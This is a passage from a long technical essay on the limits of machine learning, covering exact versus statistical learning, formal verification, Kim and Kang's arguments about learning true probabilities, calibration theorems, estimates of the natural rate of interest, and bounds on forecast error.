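None of these guarantees specifies how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. An algorithm that could calculate a sufficient length could also determine whether two C-RASP programs always give the same answer, by comparing them on every string up to that length. No algorithm can do this for every pair. For a fragment of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, the paper gives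 a bound that is computable but exponential. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also covers only fixed precision, and concludes that C-RASP as a whole is too broad for useful bounds. These are worst-case results, so a transformer may still learn a simple task from fairly short examples.

### Exact learning and statistical learning

Even if every input can occur in the training data, a random sample may not distinguish two functions. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the input is a pair of whole numbers. One possible target returns "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other returns "yes" only if it is larger. The two differ only when the numbers are equal, which for random 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) pairs.

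A learner that has not seen an equal pair has the same evidence for both targets. With fewer than 2³¹ examples (about 2.1 billion), the chance of seeing no equal pair is above one half. When the learner sees none, its guess can be right for at most one target, so for at least one target its overall probability of failure is at least one quarter.

Confusing the two functions hardly matters by the usual statistical standard, because the error rate is only 1 in 4.3 billion. György and colleagues use a stricter standard, exact learning, which requires the right answer on every input. This is equivalent to having no error under any distribution of inputs. The difference would matter to a shop that used the function to check whether a payment covers a bill, since customers usually pay exactly what they owe.

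Under the theorem, a learner can still succeed on one of the two targets by always choosing it, but many learning algorithms have no such bias. Swapping the two numbers and then swapping "yes" and "no" turns "at least as large" into "larger", so an algorithm that treats all input positions alike and both labels alike cannot be biased in advance toward either function. György and colleagues show that standard multilayer networks with suitably random starting weights, trained by gradient descent, have these symmetries and so need exponentially many random examples.

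Well-chosen examples remove the difficulty. A single equal pair with its label separates the two functions. Both are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the input bits with a threshold. György and colleagues prove that any linear classifier on d bits has a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which one standard algorithm will learn it exactly. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of billions. But someone who knows the target has to choose the examples, and the right set depends on the learning algorithm.

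Changing the task can also help. György and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic problems, with and without written reasoning steps. It was much more accurate with the steps, solving 100 percent of new problems of the same type and 99.9 percent of problems generated in a different way, though this is still not exact.

György and colleagues conclude that statistical learning is unsuited to reliable deduction and that researchers should aim for exactness instead. Their theorems support the claim that low average error does not guarantee exactness. Their evidence about leading AI systems is weaker and dated. It includes GPT-4's 0.6 percent success rate on travel planning, and they acknowledge that newer models often fix reported failures. A trained network could also happen to be exact, but testing cannot easily confirm this, because even two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion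 billion, possible combinations.

### Checking the output

A system can produce reliably correct results without containing an exactly correct function, if a separate checker verifies its outputs. György and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language. If the learned part makes poor suggestions, the search takes longer, but the checker still rejects every invalid proof. Zhao puts such tasks at the top of the scale of feedback.

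Proofs can cover whole pieces of software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. If the compiler and hardware work correctly, the proof rules out memory errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. It covers every input in its range, not just the ones someone has tested. People wrote the seL4 proof, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, so a model that often makes mistakes could still supply a valid one.

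However, a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. If a shop's programmer writes "larger" in the specification but means "at least as large", the checker will accept a program that rejects exact payments. Models can also make mistakes when translating ordinary language into a formal statement. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76 percent of problems that resembled its training data and 46 percent of those that did not. Many targets also have no specification to check against. For example, a proof can establish that a program computes m₁m₂/r² correctly, but showing that planets obey that law requires observations.

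## Can a machine learn the true probabilities?

Observations can show where a planet was, but not what the chance of rain was on a day that turned out wet. In *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, Kim (2024) argues that a machine can learn a true probability if and only if it observes that probability directly, which roughly means counting how often something happens in a population available to it. Kim's theorem assumes that the machine has unlimited time, memory and data.

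### What Kim means by learning

Kim's target is again an objective chance, which may depend on facts that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one, and nothing else affects it. Then 40 percent of days are rainy in the long run, because 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. Kim does not assume that such chances exist. If they don't, that alone is enough to prevent machines from learning them.

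The argument starts from a definition: a machine learns a target when it succeeds in computing it, after processing as much data as it likes. Kim treats learning as the acquisition of knowledge, so a single right answer is not enough for success, because it could be luck. Kim and Kang compare this to reading the time from a broken clock, which is right twice a day. The machine therefore has to be right "most of the time", which Kim takes to mean on all but finitely many occasions, and it also has to be assured that it is right. (By contrast, *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) separates learning from knowledge and gives examples of full learning without it.)

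The last premise is that a forecast is right only if it exactly equals the true chance. In our example, a machine that forecasts 70 percent after every rainy day and 20 percent after every dry day is always right. A machine that forecasts 69 percent after every rainy day is wrong each time.

### Forecasters who are certain of their own calibration

Kim's proof uses the idea of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, rain falls on 30 percent of the days for which it forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. By a version of the law of large numbers, a machine that forecasts the exact chance on all but finitely many days is calibrated with probability one. But a calibrated forecaster may never give the right chance, like one who says 40 percent every day in our example. In a related criticism, the 1984 paper *The calibration question*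 argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event.

The statistician Philip Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Coherent here means that all its forecasts follow from a single probability distribution, Π, by the rules of probability. The forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and someone selects test days by any rule that does not use the outcome of the day in question. Let pₙ be the share of rainy days among the first n test days, and qₙ the average forecast for them. If the rule selects infinitely many days, then

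Π(pₙ − qₙ → 0) = 1.

The proof uses the error of each forecast, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it does not. According to Π, this error has an average of zero given everything known the day before, and a variance of at most 1/4. Dividing the error on the nth test day by n gives terms whose variances total at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so the sum of these terms converges with probability one. A standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

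Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and over many years the maximum exceeds it on 80 percent of days. Dawid points out that, under the theorem, a coherent forecaster must still "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". It also can't raise its forecasts to make up for past errors, because Π already determines how it should respond to every possible record. Dawid wrote that this conflict shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that it is not unreasonable to expect calibration in the infinitely distant future, and that no finite record can rule it out.

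The forecaster's certainty also depends on seeing the earlier outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if it knows all of them, but otherwise expects this only under a further condition.

### Oakes's counterexample

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that there is none. For any forecaster, let the true chance of rain depend on the forecast x as follows:

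f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½, and f(x) = 1 − x otherwise.

When the forecast is 0.3, the chance of rain is 0.8, so it rains on 80 percent of the days with that forecast. If the forecaster notices this and switches to 0.8, the chance falls to 0.2. No forecast equals the resulting chance. Putnam similarly constructs a sequence to defeat a given predictor.

Dawid's and Oakes's results are compatible because Dawid's forecaster is certain of calibration under its own distribution, while Oakes's rain follows a different one. Kim goes further and concludes that no distribution can give its own calibration a probability of one, which contradicts Dawid's theorem. Kim reasons that a machine able to imagine Oakes's rain cannot rule it out. But a coherent forecaster's forecasts already include such doubts. If it thinks there is one chance in ten that tomorrow's chance of rain is 0.8 and otherwise expects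 0.3, its forecast is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35, not 0.3.

### "Perverse" nature

Kim grants that real weather may never behave as Oakes imagined, and so uses a broader idea. "Nature", a metaphor for whatever process generates the data, is perverse towards a machine's forecast of 0.3 if the true chance differs from 0.3 on infinitely many of the days when the machine makes that forecast.

Kim then treats forecasting as a game in which nature and the machine each choose a number, and the machine wins if the numbers match. The machine can always win if it sees nature's number first. If they choose at the same time, the numbers may differ. Kim infers that when this happens on infinitely many days, nature has some chance of being perverse towards every forecast, so the machine cannot learn any true probability.

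The true chance might instead depend on the forecast in a way that makes some forecasts wrong but not others. For example, there might be a day after which the true chance is 0.3 whenever the machine forecasts 0.3. Kim argues that the machine still has not learned the chance unless it is assured that this day has come, which means giving probability one to there being no more deviations.

| Does the true chance keep differing from the forecast? | Is the machine certain that this has stopped? | Does the machine learn, according to Kim? |
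|---|---|---|
| Yes, infinitely often | No | No |
| Yes, infinitely often | Yes, wrongly | No |
| No, it stops | No | No |
| No, it stops | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the machine can collect the events after that day into a population and calculate their frequency, which Kim identifies with the true chance. Kim calls this direct observation and concludes that machines learn the true probabilities they directly observe and no others.

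### Two gaps in the proof

One step in the proof is false as stated. Kim claims that if nature has any chance of being perverse towards a forecast, the machine has no guarantee of calibration. The earlier forecaster who says 40 percent every day is a counterexample. The true chance is always 70 or 20 percent, so nature is perverse towards this forecast, yet the share of rainy days converges to 40 percent with probability one. Kim dismisses deviations that cancel out on average because nature would then lose the game in the long run and so "has no reason" to behave that way. That doesn't rule them out, because nature is only a metaphor and has no reason to try to win.

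Kim uses this step to show that "most of the time" must mean on all but finitely many occasions. Without the step, we have to assume that standard, and then we don't need calibration to show that perversity prevents learning, because a machine that is wrong infinitely often fails the standard by definition.

It also doesn't follow that mismatches will continue forever just because one is possible every day. Suppose the true chance of rain on day t is 0.8 with probability 1/t², and 0.3 otherwise. A machine that always forecasts 0.3 may be wrong on any day. But the expected number of wrong forecasts is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.6, so with probability one there are only finitely many, and nature is not perverse towards 0.3.

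### Exactly right or closer and closer

Requiring exact equality is much stricter than requiring statistical consistency. Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads, and a machine uses the observed frequency of heads as its forecast. This frequency can be exactly 0.6 only when the number of tosses is a multiple of five. The forecast is therefore wrong after at least four of every five tosses, however long the tossing continues, so by Kim's standard the machine never learns the chance. But after 10,000 tosses, the forecast is within 0.02 of the truth with a probability above 99.9 percent, and it converges to the truth with probability one.

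In an appendix, Kim wrongly treats the two standards as equivalent. For every ε above zero, the probability that the frequency stays within ε of the chance from the nth observation onwards tends to one as n grows. Kim infers that the probability of its staying exactly equal to the chance also tends to one, but for the coin that probability is zero for every n. The inference fails because the required sample size depends on ε, and no single size works for every ε.

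A machine can sometimes do better than the observed frequency. The rule that worked through a list of fractions would eventually settle on exactly 3/5 for Peirce's urn. *Identification of probabilities* (2017) also reports "surprisingly positive and general results" on inferring a probabilistic model from a sample. But the list rule gives no assurance that its answer is right. However many times someone tosses a coin, a chance of 0.6001 could have produced the same record as a chance of 0.6, so a machine that doesn't rule out such alternatives never gives 0.6 a probability of one. In Kim's terms, such a machine "tolerates error", and a machine that does so infinitely often does not learn.

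A machine that ignores every toss can pass Kim's test. Suppose a programmer happens to fix its forecast at the true chance, 0.6, and makes it completely certain, so that no toss changes the forecast. The machine is right every time and assured of being right, so it qualifies as able to learn the chance under one of Kim's corollaries. But it succeeds by luck, which Kim wanted to exclude.

We could exclude this machine by requiring that it would not have been certain if the chance had been different, and some of Kim's conditions can be read that way. But any finite record from a coin with a constant chance of 0.6 could also come from a coin whose chance will change tomorrow. A machine that bases its certainty on the record would be equally certain in both cases, so no machine could meet the requirement for future tosses. Depending on how it is read, the assurance condition therefore either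 admits lucky guesses or rules out learning the chance of heads from any finite record.

### Populations and repetition

Much of the theorem also follows from how Kim defines direct observation. A machine directly observes a probability only if a population is available in principle, the machine calculates a frequency in it, and that frequency is the true probability. Such a machine is therefore right by definition. This makes sense for an urn of 1,000 balls, because someone who counts 600 white ones has found the exact chance of drawing white at random. But for a coin, the population is an endless series of tosses, which has a frequency only in the limit, while Kim's success criterion applies to forecasts made at finite times.

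Kim says that the theorem lets machines do without the assumption of independence, but not without some assumption of identical distribution. Dropping independence gains very little. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever has happened so far, the chance of three rainy days in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is what independence means. Dawid applies the same fact to the 50 percent temperature forecasts. The yes-or-no events that Kim selects are therefore i.i.d., apart from finitely many exceptions.

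The second claim is substantive. It allows the chance of rain to vary from day to day, because Kim compares only days with the same forecast. A machine could keep separate tallies for days that follow rain and days that follow dry weather, just as it could for odd and even days. But Kim assumes that days of each kind keep recurring, and learning does not always require that. Something has to stay the same from day to day, but it can be the rule that sets the chances instead of the chances themselves. Suppose the chance of rain on day t is θt/(t + 1), where θ is unknown. If θ is 0.6, the chances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.48 and so on, and no chance ever recurs. The share of rainy days still converges to θ, so a machine given the formula can forecast each day's chance more and more accurately. If θ is a ratio of whole numbers, the machine can find it exactly after finitely many mistakes.

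Another objection is that there may be no true probability to observe. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that there is none for predictions about people. They imagine millions of credit records in which only three people share a favourable profile, and two of the three defaulted. In this population, the default rate for that profile is two-thirds, but one more borrower with the same profile would change it to one-half or three-quarters. They also trained models to predict income from US census data, using either one year of records or four. For well-tuned models in the four largest states, about 10 percent of the predictions differed by at least 10 percent between the two choices, although accuracy hardly changed.

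Höltgen and Williamson show that learning theory does not need a true distribution, because it can instead count the possible ways to draw a training set from a finite population. Suppose the functions being learned are thresholds, the training set has 40,000 records, and at least as many remain. Their bound implies that fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible draws give any threshold an error rate on the remaining records that differs from its training error by more than five percentage points. This is a fact about the population, but anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think that the actual draw was not one of the exceptions. Drawing the records at random would provide that reason.

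### Should a Bayesian expect to find the truth?

Kim's demand for assurance bears on an older dispute about how confident Bayesians should be. In 1953 the mathematician Joseph Doob published a general convergence theorem that applies to a Bayesian who observes an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, explains that for any hypothesis about the sequence, the Bayesian is certain in advance that its degree of belief will tend to one if the hypothesis is true and to zero if it is false. Critics have pointed out that this establishes only that the Bayesian expects to converge to the truth, not that it will.

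In 1963 the statistician David Freedman showed that a Bayesian's beliefs can settle on the wrong distribution even when the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true one, however small. In his examples, the data are independent draws of whole numbers from an unknown distribution. These examples do not contradict Doob's theorem, because the prior gives zero probability to the set of distributions for which the beliefs fail to converge to the truth. Such failures cannot happen when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so a Bayesian whose prior covers every possible bias of a coin will converge to the true one.

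In 2013 Belot argued that Doob's theorem is a liability for Bayesians because it makes them immodest. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a sequence eventually becomes constant, which no finite number of observations can prove or refute. Suppose a Bayesian gives half its belief to a fair coin and divides the other half among all the eventually constant sequences, so that each has some positive probability. A long enough run of 0s makes the Bayesian nearly certain that the sequence has become constant, and a long enough patternless stretch after that makes it nearly certain that the sequence never will. If such runs and stretches alternate forever, the hypothesis is false, but the Bayesian's belief in it keeps swinging up and down. Belot proved that for suitably open-minded Bayesians, failures to converge are typical in a topological sense, even though these Bayesians have to give them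 a total probability of zero.

Some philosophers reply that topology is irrelevant to probability. Others allow for modesty by giving up precise probabilities, or the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up. Huttegger keeps the basic assumptions of probability theory but uses a version that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. In this version, a Bayesian can give a positive probability, not just an infinitely small one, to never converging on hypotheses that it expects to be beyond the reach of finite evidence.

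This dispute counts against making certainty a condition of learning. Coherence alone makes every Bayesian certain of its calibration, even one forecasting the rain in Oakes's example, so that certainty is no evidence of success. Kim also requires the learner to be certain that its forecast now matches the true chance, which would disqualify a learner that remained uncertain, however accurate it became.

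### The 2026 revision

Other researchers do not seem to have published a reply to Kim's paper, but Kim and Kang have since revised the theory. Their 2026 version requires only that a machine's estimate converge to the true probability, which removes the objection about exact equality. It also replaces the demand for assurance with a demand that the machine prove, in a formal system, that its estimate converges. The proof must follow from the axioms of arithmetic, mathematical definitions and the record of the machine's observations. The machine may not assume that the data are i.i.d., or anything else general about them that the record does not imply.

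A record of past tosses does not logically imply anything about the future chance of heads, so a machine cannot derive convergence for a coin in this way. It can do so for a finite collection that it can examine completely, such as the finite, idealised body of text in which Kim and Kang define the probability of a sentence. Their revised condition therefore comes close to restating Hume's point about induction. Statisticians can accept this and still prove that the frequency of heads converges if the tosses are i.i.d. The disagreement would then be mainly about the word "learn" if Kim and Kang did not also hold that a machine cannot approximate a probability that even an ideal machine could not learn.

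## The argument that an unlearnable truth cannot be approximated

Kim and Kang argue that a machine that cannot learn a true probability cannot approximate it either. If they are right, the limit matters even to an engineer who needs only a close guess. Their Theorem 10 states that if a machine cannot learn the true probability even from infinitely many examples, it cannot tell whether a guess made from a finite sample is a good or a bad approximation to that probability.

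1. The target f\* exists, but the machine cannot learn it.
2. Learning a function means succeeding in computing it, so the machine cannot compute f\*.
3. The distance from a guess g to the target is ℓ(g, f\*), where ℓ is a measure such as the average error or the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Calculating it takes both g and f\* as inputs.
4. Since the machine cannot compute f\*, it cannot compute ℓ(g, f\*).
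5. The machine therefore cannot evaluate whether g is within any bound of f\*.

Kim and Kang then write that the machine cannot "obtain" a good or bad approximation, and conclude that it cannot estimate the target at all.

The move from step 1 to step 2 is doubtful. Kim's definition of learning requires the machine to be assured that it is right, so a machine can compute a function correctly without having learned it. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.6, a one-line program computes that chance, and another computes the distance from any guess to 0.6. The machine does not know which program gives the true chance, but that does not make the distance impossible to calculate.

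### The natural rate of interest

Kim and Kang apply the theorem to r-star, the natural rate of interest. In *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, defines r-star as the inflation-adjusted short-term interest rate that economists would expect when the economy is at full strength and inflation is stable. An actual rate below r-star stimulates the economy, and a rate above it holds the economy back.

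Economists cannot observe r-star directly, because the economy is rarely in the state that defines it. *All the Stars We Cannot See* (Williams, 2025) quotes an economist who wrote in 1931 that "like faith, it is seen by its works". Modern models also infer r-star from its effects, by assuming that demand depends partly on the gap between the actual rate and r-star. Suppose that in one model, output falls half a percent below capacity for each percentage point by which the actual rate exceeds r-star. If the actual rate is 2 percent and output is half a percent below capacity, r-star should be 1 percent. But other disturbances also move output, and economists have to estimate capacity too.

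The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) compares six estimates for the last quarter of 2025, which vary widely, from a little under 1 percent to a little over 3 percent.

Kim and Kang call r-star unlearnable because it is "a model-based estimate, not actual data". This confuses the estimate with its target. If r-star were the output of a model, a machine could compute it exactly by running the model, whose code the New York Fed publishes. The argument makes sense only if r-star is the rate that the models are used to estimate, which is neither data nor an estimate.

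### Close guesses that nobody can certify

Having a good approximation is different from knowing that one has it. Chaitin's number Omega, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, separates the two. Suppose we toss a coin to choose each bit of a computer program, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Omega is the probability that the program we get eventually halts:

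Ω = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that halt.

A machine can approach Omega from below by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time. Whenever a program of n bits halts, the machine adds 2⁻ⁿ to a running total. If a three-bit program halts first and a five-bit program halts next, the total goes from 0 to 1/8 and then to 5/32. The total never falls and it converges to Omega, so at some point it comes within a billionth of Omega and stays there.

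But no program can compute, for every level of accuracy, a time by which the total has reached it. Suppose a program could compute, for any n, a time when the total was less than 2⁻ⁿ below Omega. Any program of at most n bits still running at that time would never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Omega. We could then determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

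Kim and Kang's further step therefore fails. The machine obtains better and better approximations to a number that no machine can compute, even though it cannot certify them all.

Part of the theorem is right, as Omega also shows. If a machine could find a guess for every distance ε and establish that the guess is within ε of the target, it could compute the target to any accuracy. So for a target that no machine can compute to any accuracy, there must be some ε such that no machine can certify a guess as being within ε. Kim and Kang's 2026 restatement is a claim of this kind. It is much weaker than Theorem 10, because that ε may be tiny, and the machine may still be able to certify larger distances. For example, suppose that every program starting with a 1 runs forever. Omega is then at most one half, so once the running total passes 0.4, we know that it is within 0.1 of Omega.

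### Bounding a distance without computing the target

A machine may be able to show that a distance is below some limit even if it cannot compute the distance. For example, the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0 and 100 percent, so a forecast of 50 percent is within 50 percentage points of it. This bound is too wide to be useful, but it contradicts step 5, the claim that the machine cannot place the guess within any bound.

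A hold-out test can give a more useful bound. Suppose a spam filter mislabels 200 of 10,000 fresh emails, drawn independently from the mail it will receive. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 percent confidence, its true error is below

0.02 + √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percent. An exact calculation lowers this to about 2.3 percent. The test needs the correct labels of those 10,000 emails, which people can supply by reading them. Nobody has to be able to compute f\* for any other email. If some of the labels are wrong at random, the measured error is usually higher than the filter's rate of disagreement with f\*, so the upper limit still holds but is looser.

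Theorem 10 concerns probabilities, though, and nobody can label a day with its true chance of rain. The outcomes still provide some information. Let p be the true chance of rain on a given day and q the forecast, and let the penalty be the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The average penalty is then

(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is never negative, so the average penalty is at least the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 daily forecasts, each made before the outcome is known, and its average penalty is 0.04. With 95 percent confidence, the average squared distance from the true chances is at most 0.04 + √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.052. The typical distance is therefore at most 23 percentage points.

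This calculation holds even if the days are not i.i.d., because a version of Hoeffding's inequality covers sequences in which each day's chance depends on the past in any way. The true chance can change every day and never recur. The machine may be unable to learn any of these chances by Kim's standard, but it can still bound its average distance from them.

The bound applies only to the days in the test, and it is weak when outcomes really are a matter of chance. If the true chance is 50 percent every day and the machine always forecasts exactly that, its average penalty is 0.25. The penalty alone then shows only that the forecasts are typically within 50 points of the truth, which is always true of a 50 percent forecast.

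### When the new cases differ from the test

Kim and Kang could reply to the spam test, as they do to PAC learning, that the machine must first learn that its data come from one distribution. The 3.4 percent limit does apply only to mail like that in the test.

Random sampling answers this when the cases already exist, as with the well-shaken urn. A researcher can test a filter on 10,000 random emails from last year's archive, but can't draw a random sample of next year's emails.

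In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove something about next year's mail that is close to what Kim and Kang want. They consider a researcher who knows everything about the old labelled mail and everything about the new mail except its labels. Without further assumptions about the filter, the researcher can work out its accuracy on the new mail if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about what has changed, determines how likely each new email is to be spam. In this situation, working out the accuracy of filters in general is as hard as finding the best one.

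Suppose half of the old mail is spam, and 90 percent of the spam contains a link, compared with 30 percent of the legitimate mail. A filter that labels every email with a link as spam mislabels 20 percent of this mail. Later, the share of emails with links falls from 60 to 36 percent. This drop has at least two possible explanations.

| What changed | What stayed the same | The filter's new error |
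|---|---|---|
| Spam fell from 50 to 10 percent of the mail | How often spam and honest mail contain links | 28% |
| People send fewer links | The chance of spam among emails with links, and among those without | 17% |

The unlabelled mail looks the same in both cases, because the filter's only input is whether a message contains a link. A method that estimates the filter's error correctly under one explanation will therefore be wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change. This includes their own method, which predicts the filter's accuracy from its confidence and was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their experiments.

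But the researcher can still set limits on the error. If one of the two explanations in the table must be right, the error is between 17 and 28 percent. If the researcher can assume only that no event's probability has changed by more than one percentage point since the hold-out test, the filter that had an error below 3.4 percent now has an error below 4.4 percent.

If we accept Kim and Kang's reply in full, the theorem shows only that a machine cannot judge a guess about unseen cases without an assumption that connects them to the cases it has seen. This is also true of learnable targets. Kim and Kang's example of a learnable target is the frequency of a sentence in the "ideal corpus", a complete record of what people have said and written, and they hold that practical approximations of it can work well in principle. Real machines see only part of this record, so to judge such an approximation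 they have to assume that the part resembles the whole. If this assumption is acceptable for sentences, Kim and Kang need a reason to reject it for spam. If it is never acceptable, it makes no difference whether the target is learnable.

### No labels, or no target

The argument is strongest for targets like r-star, whose true value can never be observed. An estimate of r-star therefore cannot be tested against held-out true values. Any limit on its error has to come from a model of how r-star affects the things economists can observe.

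The data may not reveal a hidden quantity such as r-star, even if the model is correct and all its parameters are known. Buncic, Pagan and Robinson (2024) point out in *Recovering Stars in Macroeconomics* that this can happen when a model has more random shocks than observed variables. Buncic and Pagan (2022) found that many hidden quantities cannot be recovered in a range of popular models.

Suppose economists observe a number each year that is the sum of the target and an unrelated disturbance. Both follow bell curves with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each year is independent of the others. If the sum is 2, the target might be 2 and the disturbance 0, but many other combinations are possible. The best estimate of the target is half the sum. The economists can never determine the target exactly in any year, however much data they collect, but under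 the model their estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of it 95 percent of the time. So they can know how accurate their estimate is even though they cannot recover the target.

That knowledge is only as reliable as the model, however, and we cannot fully check the model against the data. If the target were 3 points higher on average and the disturbance 3 points lower, the sums would be the same, but the estimates would be 3 points too low on average. Real models of r-star make more predictions than this one, so economists can test them in more ways, but every test still relies on assumptions about r-star's effects. Here Kim and Kang are right that a machine cannot check its guess against the truth, and more data will not help settle the assumptions that no observation can test.

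Their stronger claim, that no machine can estimate r-star, does not follow. A poor estimate can still be useful, and economists can study how useful. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026) compares rules for setting interest rates in a simulated economy, where the natural rate is known because the simulation generates it. One rule follows a short-run version of the natural rate, and another follows a medium-run version that smooths out brief changes. If the central bank knows both exactly, the short-run rule keeps unemployment about 0.2 percentage points closer to its target. With realistic measurement errors, the medium-run rule does slightly better and moves interest rates less. But the model also determines the size of those errors, so the comparison depends on the model.

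Williams, president of the New York Fed and co-developer of the best-known r-star model, regards the uncertainty as inherent in the problem. He notes that mistaken views about natural rates contributed to poor economic performance and rising inflation expectations in the United States in the late 1960s and 1970s. Yet he concludes that central banks should use the estimates with caution rather than give them up. Kim and Kang leave open how to forecast the economy without r-star, but Williams describes a way to set interest rates that relies less on it. Under a "difference rule", the central bank raises or lowers its rate in response to inflation and changes in economic activity, without first estimating the natural rate.

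Kim and Kang's proof also covers the possibility that the target does not exist. R-star may not exist, since economists define it in more than one way. Some define it as the rate that balances saving and investment, for example, and the six estimates may differ partly because they have different targets. If there is no fact about which rate is natural, no estimate is close to it or far from it. Even a person with unlimited knowledge could not measure the distance, so the problem has nothing to do with the limits of machines. A central bank can still check whether following an estimate keeps inflation near 2 percent, since it can observe inflation.

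### The limits-to-learning gap

Stock returns are an intermediate case. Investors observe the return each month, but not how much of it someone could have predicted. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) shows how to calculate a minimum distance between a model's forecasts and the best possible ones without finding the best ones.

They write the return as y = f + ε, where f is the predictable part and ε is noise with variance σ². If the model forecasts f̂, its average squared error is

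E(y − f̂)² = E(f − f̂)² + σ².

As with the rain forecasts, the measured error combines the distance to the target with unpredictable noise. For rain, we used this to find an upper bound on that distance. Chen and colleagues find a lower bound by working out how much noise the model must have fitted in its training data.

The method applies to models that forecast with a weighted sum of past returns, where the weights depend only on the predictors, such as bond yields. Each past return contains noise, so the forecast contains noise too. If the noise in each return has variance σ² and the weights are w₁, …, w_T, the noise in the forecast adds σ²(w₁² + … + w_T²) to the average squared error. The limits-to-learning gap, L, is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test months. A researcher can calculate it from the predictors alone. In large samples, the average squared error is at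 least σ²(1 + L).

Forecasters usually report R², the share of the variation in returns that their forecasts account for. It is negative if the forecasts do worse than always predicting zero. Let R² be the model's result on the test data and R\*² the result for someone who knew f. The bound then becomes

R\*² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L).

Suppose a model forecasts each return as the average of the last four. Each weight is 1/4, so L is 4 × 1/16 = 0.25. If returns were unpredictable, the noise in the forecasts would push R² down to −25 percent. A model with an R² of zero must therefore have picked up some real pattern, and the formula implies that at least 0.25/1.25 = 20 percent of the variation in returns is predictable.

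Chen and colleagues applied the method to monthly US financial data, training models on the years 1933 to 1989 and testing them on 1990 to 2024. The models used up to 20,000 features, generated by applying random formulas to the predictors. They tried two types of formula, tanh and ReLU, which give separate lower bounds. For each target, they also looked for the model with the highest R² on the test data. Before making forecasts, they removed from every series the part that its own previous value predicts.

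| Target | Lower bound on R\*², tanh | Lower bound on R\*², ReLU | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividends relative to share prices | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the bound of 19 percent is right, even the best model of stock returns misses most of what is predictable. We can then judge the model to be a bad approximation without learning the target, which machines cannot do according to Theorem 10. However, the method cannot show that a guess is good. For example, the best forecasts of the Treasury bill rate match the bound of 10 percent, but the rate may be far more predictable than that.

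Some evidence suggests that the bounds are informative. In simulations where Chen and colleagues set the predictable share themselves, the 95 percent lower bound stayed below it. Across the 14 real targets, the tanh bounds correlated at 0.80 with the best results from the more flexible of their two model types.

The figures for real returns are less reliable than the formula. The proof assumes that the noise is i.i.d. and independent of every month's predictors. But the predictors include the previous month's return, which contains that month's noise, so the second assumption is false for these data. The simulations do not test the effect of this violation, because they generate the noise separately from the predictors. The table also reports the highest of the bounds from models with different numbers of features, and the highest of many 95 percent bounds is wrong more than 5 percent of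 the time unless the bounds rise and fall together. The stock market's true predictability may therefore be much lower than 19 percent, or even than 9 percent.

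## Targets that can be approximated though not learned, and targets that cannot

A target that cannot be learned can sometimes still be approximated, depending on why the learning fails. In the "all numbers but one" problem, no learner can identify every target from its members alone, yet someone who always guesses "all numbers" is wrong about at most one number. Kim and Kang's Theorem 10 treats all unlearnable targets alike, so it does not account for cases like this. But for some other targets, a learner that fails to identify the target does no better than a coin toss.

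### A straight line for a parabola

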